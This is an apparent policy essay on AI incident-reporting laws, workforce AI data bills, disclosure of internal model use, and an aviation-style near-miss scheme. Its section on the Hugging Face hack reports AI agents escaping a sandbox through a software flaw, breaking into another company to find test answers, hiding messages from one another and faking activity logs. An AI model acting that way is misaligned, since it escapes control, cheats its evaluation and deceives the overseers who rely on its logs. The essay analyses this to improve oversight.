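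The EU AI Act defines incidents more broadly. Its duty to report them covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A chatbot's part in a suicide could therefore count in Europe, but under the American definition it would probably count only if the developer had lost control of the model.

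| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (more than 10²⁶ operations) | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services | In force from 1 January 2027 |
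| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

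The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

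The starting point of a deadline can matter more than its length. Suppose a developer has good reason to suspect an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 31 March. If "discovering" an incident means confirming it, the report is due in California by 15 April. According to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, New York's 72 hours begin when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the report there could be due on 4 March.

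California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't. The fines are also small for the biggest companies. Anthropic had revenue of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, or $1 million roughly every 15 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, 3% would be just over $1 billion.

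### A hack that didn't qualify

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents. The company had been testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with the usual safety filters switched off.

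OpenAI had confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

Nobody was injured, so the hack could only have qualified under the fourth category, deception. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception against the developer. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena think the hack arguably passes that part of the definition. KQED oversimplified when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing,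 and they thought it would be hardest to show that the hack demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Better evidence of deception came out in late August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. A deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The new evidence might not have changed his answer, since the deception would still have had to show a higher risk of catastrophe. Even so, to decide whether the law requires a report, a company or an official must already know much of what the report is supposed to tell them.

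The public knows about the faked logs because OpenAI gave the researchers access, under conditions it set. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation, which may uncover more because he doesn't need to accept such conditions.

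OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but now wants a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

### What California's law has produced

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new frontier model. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill noted that it set no particular standards for these disclosures, so two companies can comply without giving comparable information.

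Outsiders can still check whether a company follows its published framework, as SB 53 requires. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). The allegation doesn't establish a violation, but breaking such a promise can now lead to a fine, whereas before SB 53 it would mainly have been embarrassing.

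Incident reports are much harder to check. Developers and members of the public file them confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Each report only has to give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

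The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised, aggregated summaries each year, beginning on 1 January 2027. Until the first one appears, outsiders can't tell whether the office has received any reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A lack of reports wouldn't show whether companies were complying, because the reporting threshold is so high that a fully compliant industry might have nothing to report.

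The summaries may not be very informative either. There are few frontier developers, so a useful description of a single incident would often identify the company. If the office reports only that one company had one incident involving deception, it will protect the company's identity but give legislators almost nothing to act on.

Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. In California they do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's office must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip assessments, or do them badly, when they must report only if they do an assessment. SB 53 reduces this problem by making each company describe how it assesses internal risks and follow that description, though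 each company still writes its own.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called for an approach of "trust but verify". Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a guide written with a dozen others, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. The final law contains more trust than verification. An earlier version would have made developers undergo annual outside audits, according to the California State Assembly, but the legislature dropped that requirement. (One of Ziosi's co-authors has since joined the office that receives California's incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

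### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version from May, sets out how audits would work. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. Auditors can read the unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the law, although the developer may ban them from taking notes or make them work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

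These audits would give outsiders much more reason to believe a company's safety documents. They would do less for incident reports. In the May version, the auditor checks compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. An auditor would probably examine the company's procedure for identifying incidents, since the framework must describe one, but nobody would have to search the company's logs for incidents it had missed or decided not to report.

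### What US law leaves unreported

No general federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes other laws that might apply. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal data leak. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

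Suppose a model under development escapes its sandbox, and staff shut it down an hour later. No personal data leaks, and the financial loss is too small to matter to investors. These laws wouldn't clearly require the company to tell anyone, even if it had learned something alarming about its model. SB 53 would require a report only if the escape had injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or met every condition of the deception category. The securities rule wouldn't apply to OpenAI anyway, because it has no listed shares.

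The frontier laws will also rarely apply to ordinary harms from released products, such as a chatbot giving one person dangerous medical advice or an automated system wrongly rejecting a thousand job applicants.

### Usage data that companies could choose to share

The incident laws don't cover how many people use AI or what they use it for. On 30 April, U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced a bill that deals directly with this kind of data, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4476. Under the bill, AI providers and their business customers could submit aggregated figures to the Labor Department on the tasks people use AI for, broken down by place and age group and tracked over time. The department would then publish combined data in an online database.

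The bill's most useful feature is a common set of task categories, which the department would have to establish through a public rulemaking. OpenAI and Anthropic classify different units in different ways, so even a few shared categories would make their data easier to compare. The companies might still use different units, because the department's guidance on reporting formats would be non-binding.

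Combining the data would create a new problem. Suppose two providers take part, one with 80 million interactions a month, a quarter of them about coding, and the other with 20 million, three-quarters of them about coding.

| What the department has | Published coding share |
|---|---|
| Shares and totals from both providers | 35% |
| Shares from both providers, but no totals | 50%, if it takes a simple average |
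| Data from the larger provider only | 25% |

The bill calls for data on the distribution of interactions but doesn't expressly include their number. Without those counts, the department's figure could be 15 points too high in this example. Even with them, the published share would fall from 35% to 25% if the smaller provider stopped reporting, although nobody had changed how they used AI. The department would have trouble explaining the drop because it can't attribute data to a particular company. If only two companies take part, each could also subtract its own figures from the total to find the other's, so the department might have to withhold the data altogether.

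Companies could submit only data at least 91 days old. OpenAI published its Signals data for September on 26 October, so the government's database would be less current than the data one company already publishes voluntarily. But a company's first submission could cover the previous two years, which would give researchers some historical data.

The new database's biggest gap would probably be business use, because the bill excludes any information that a provider's contracts define as confidential, and companies write those contracts. OpenAI's Signals data already leaves out company accounts, so both sources could miss the same work.

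Federal agencies couldn't count a company's decision not to report against it. This protects companies with a good reason not to report, such as a promise to their customers, but it also removes some of the pressure that might lead companies with nothing to hide to take part. Journalists and investors could still draw their own conclusions if they knew which companies had submitted data, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish a list of participants. Adding that requirement would be a simple way to strengthen the bill.

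The Office of Senator Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026) describes the bill's goal as shared datasets that the public and private sectors can use. The bill could achieve this with enough participants, and it would at least put the results in one place. But it includes no audits, and the only remedy for a knowingly false submission is a court order. The data would therefore be about as reliable as the companies' own reports, and readers could no longer see which company each figure came from.

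### Asking employers whether AI cost jobs

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, S. 3108, would require reports from employers instead of AI providers. According to National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), listed companies and federal agencies would report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained substantially because of AI, and how many posts they had left unfilled for that reason. The Labor Department could extend the requirement to some unlisted companies. It would have to publish the results within 60 days of the end of each quarter, before a company could submit data for the end of that quarter under S. 4476.

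Reports of layoffs caused by AI can be unreliable because the employer must decide what caused them. Suppose a call centre loses customers and would have cut 10 jobs anyway, but cuts 25 because it also introduces a chatbot. AI accounts for the extra 15, but the company might report all 25 to impress investors with its efficiency, or none to avoid bad publicity. Either report would be hard to disprove, since nobody can observe how many jobs the company would have cut without the chatbot.

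Including unfilled posts is sensible because companies can shrink without dismissing anyone. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank, said that data on young workers looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. But a new company that uses AI instead of creating a post wouldn't have to report that post as unfilled. The reports also wouldn't show jobs lost at a supplier whose customers had replaced its services with AI.

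The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, introduced by Senator Jim Banks, would encourage companies to share data on their adoption of AI and require them to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts*, 2026). "A factor" is a looser test than "substantially because of". In the call centre example, a company should answer yes under Banks's bill even if it thought the lost customers were the main cause. If Congress passed both bills, their results would probably differ.

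Palagashvili suggested linking companies' answers about AI use to records of their hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with similar firms that don't, without asking anyone why a job disappeared. The comparison wouldn't prove that AI caused the difference, because the firms might differ in other ways, but it would be more informative than a company's own explanation.

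### Better official statistics

Two other bills would strengthen government surveys. The AI DATA Act, S. 4742, would require the Census Bureau to ask about AI in its business survey every quarter for ten years, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026). The Bureau already asks about AI every two weeks, so the bill would mainly keep it from dropping the questions. The bill would also write three labour surveys into law, including one on how Americans spend their time. If that survey included questions about AI, it could eventually show how many working hours involve AI.

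The *AI Workforce Assessment and Research Enhancement Act* (AWARE Act), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect data on AI use. A draft from June gives the Bureau 18 months to start but doesn't specify questions, methods or how often to publish. The Bureau's statisticians could choose the best design, but they could also meet the deadline with one vague question.

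| Bill | Who supplies the data | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4476, Workforce Transparency Act | AI providers and business customers that volunteer | Tasks people use AI for, by place and age | Which company each figure describes, use covered by confidential contracts, and companies that stay out |
| S. 3108, Job Impacts Clarity Act | Listed companies and federal agencies, by law | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining that employers attribute to AI | Jobs that never existed, and most unlisted companies at first |
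| S. 4742, AI DATA Act | Businesses and households in official surveys | Long-term trends in adoption and work | What people ask AI to do in detail |
| AWARE Act | Respondents to the Bureau of Labor Statistics | AI use at work, in a form the Bureau would choose | Automated use that respondents don't know about |

None of the survey bills would prevent another break in the data, because a law that requires "questions on AI adoption" would let the Census Bureau change their wording again. Congress could also require the Bureau to ask both the old and new questions for at least one round when it changes them.

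All four bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

### AI use inside the developers

Neither surveys nor ordinary usage reports show how AI companies use their own models, yet some of the most consequential forecasts depend on it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions about the models' abilities, use, safeguards and governance, such as how long models usually work without human direction and what share of the changes to a company's main training systems a human expert reviews.

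They would also ask what share of the computing a company uses to run models internally goes to models used for sensitive work, such as AI research. This would be particularly useful to forecasters. If the share rose from 10% to 40% in a year, they could infer that AI was probably doing much more of the company's research, without relying on staff surveys that may be unreliable. They would still need to know the total, because the company could also have moved work from public models to internal ones.

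Charnock and colleagues accept that such details could help competitors or encourage them to speed up. They suggest giving the public summaries and showing auditors and regulators the rest. For computing, a company could publish "normalised" figures, perhaps an index that rises from 100 to 150, which would show a 50% increase without revealing the company's resources. But the same index could result from a rise from 2% to 3% of computing or from 40% to 60%, which have very different implications. A broad range, such as "between 40% and 60%", would give readers more information and still protect most of the secret.

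SB 53 requires developers to summarize their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The EU code asks developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies exactly what to disclose about internal use. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

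Broader disclosure standards are also at an early stage. Partnership on AI has published draft recommendations on what companies should say about AI in their financial and sustainability reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a company should first work out who will use a report and for what decision, since a benchmark score may help a researcher but mean little to an investor. They are right, but this makes a common format harder to design. It seems more realistic for every company to report a small set of facts in the same way, with separate sections for different readers, than to produce one document for everyone.

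### Getting useful reports at a reasonable cost

The best argument for a narrow law is that officials don't yet know which details matter. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment and for gathering evidence before lawmakers write stricter rules. That argument holds only if officials receive reports. Arnold and Llerena would require them for unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt. Since SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description, widening the definition of an incident need not add much work for developers.

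A definition can also be too broad. Suppose developers must report every time an agent tries to get around a restriction, and they file 10,000 reports in a year, 20 of them serious. If officials have time to read 500 and can't tell from the titles which are serious, they will on average find one of the 20. Companies that fear fines would make this worse by reporting anything that might qualify. They might also write in the cautious, generic style of the AI risk statements in annual reports.

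Regulators could ask for simple counts of minor events and detailed accounts of serious ones, much as federal crash rules set different deadlines for different crashes. They would need to define events precisely enough that two companies would count the same event the same way, and update those definitions as needed. New York's law gives its new office the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

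Reporting the share of activity monitored alongside the number of incidents would help with the complaint that honest companies look worse. Suppose two developers' agents are equally active. One developer monitors all of the activity and reports 40 escapes from the agents' restrictions, while the other monitors a tenth and reports 6. If both report those shares, a reader can estimate that the second had about 60 escapes, assuming the monitored activity was typical. Developers would then have less reason to cut monitoring to improve their numbers. An auditor could check the share by inspecting the monitoring system, which is easier than finding every missed escape.

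Privacy is a weaker objection to these reports than to publishing users' conversations. OpenAI already publishes detailed usage shares with added noise, and a count of escaped agents contains no personal data. Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because an account of how a model escaped may reveal how the company trains and tests it. Such an account may also show an attacker how to break in.

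Confidential filing deals with both problems but keeps reports from outsiders who might spot something the regulator missed. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, some of whom worked for OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face hack. Regulators could keep a report confidential while a weakness remains unfixed and publish a redacted version after a fixed delay, so that a company couldn't postpone publication indefinitely. They could also warn other developers immediately, without naming the company.

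Employees may know about incidents that their company hasn't reported. SB 53 bans retaliation against some employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. It protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer outside the safety team can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but that law may not cover an alarming incident that the company had no duty to report.

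### How aviation collects near misses

American aviation has a confidential system for reporting near misses, which the AI laws mostly don't cover. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

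The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details, adds reports to a public database and sends warnings about urgent hazards.

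The FAA will generally not fine or suspend a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots who had another violation in the previous five years. Airlines and other operators must still report accidents and certain serious incidents to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board.

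A reporting system like aviation's might have helped before the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, but SB 53 gave it no clear duty to report it. With such a system, an engineer could have described the activity to a neutral body within ten days, without first deciding whether it amounted to deception or a higher risk of catastrophe. If the report had described a weakness in the sandbox, the body could have warned every developer to check for the same weakness. We don't know whether the activity in May revealed one, or whether anyone would have acted on the warning in time.

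Anonymity would be much harder to provide for people who report AI incidents than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and many fly the same aircraft on the same routes. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about an unusual sandbox might identify the company, perhaps even the team. The neutral body would sometimes have to choose between a warning too vague to use and one that exposed its source. Legal protection for people who report would therefore matter more than it does in aviation.

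Regulators would also have to decide whom to protect. Sparing a pilot from a suspension is different from sparing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from a fine. A reporting system for AI incidents could protect individual employees fully, and give companies only a reduced penalty for incidents that they reported promptly and hadn't caused through recklessness. Victims should keep the right to sue, although this would still give companies some reason not to report incidents.

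NASA receives around 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, but it warns that they can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to report. Aviation accident rates come from required reports and separate records of flights and hours flown. A reporting system for AI modelled only on NASA's would find dangers earlier without showing whether they were becoming more common. To show that, developers would also have to report how much their agents run and how much of that activity they monitor.
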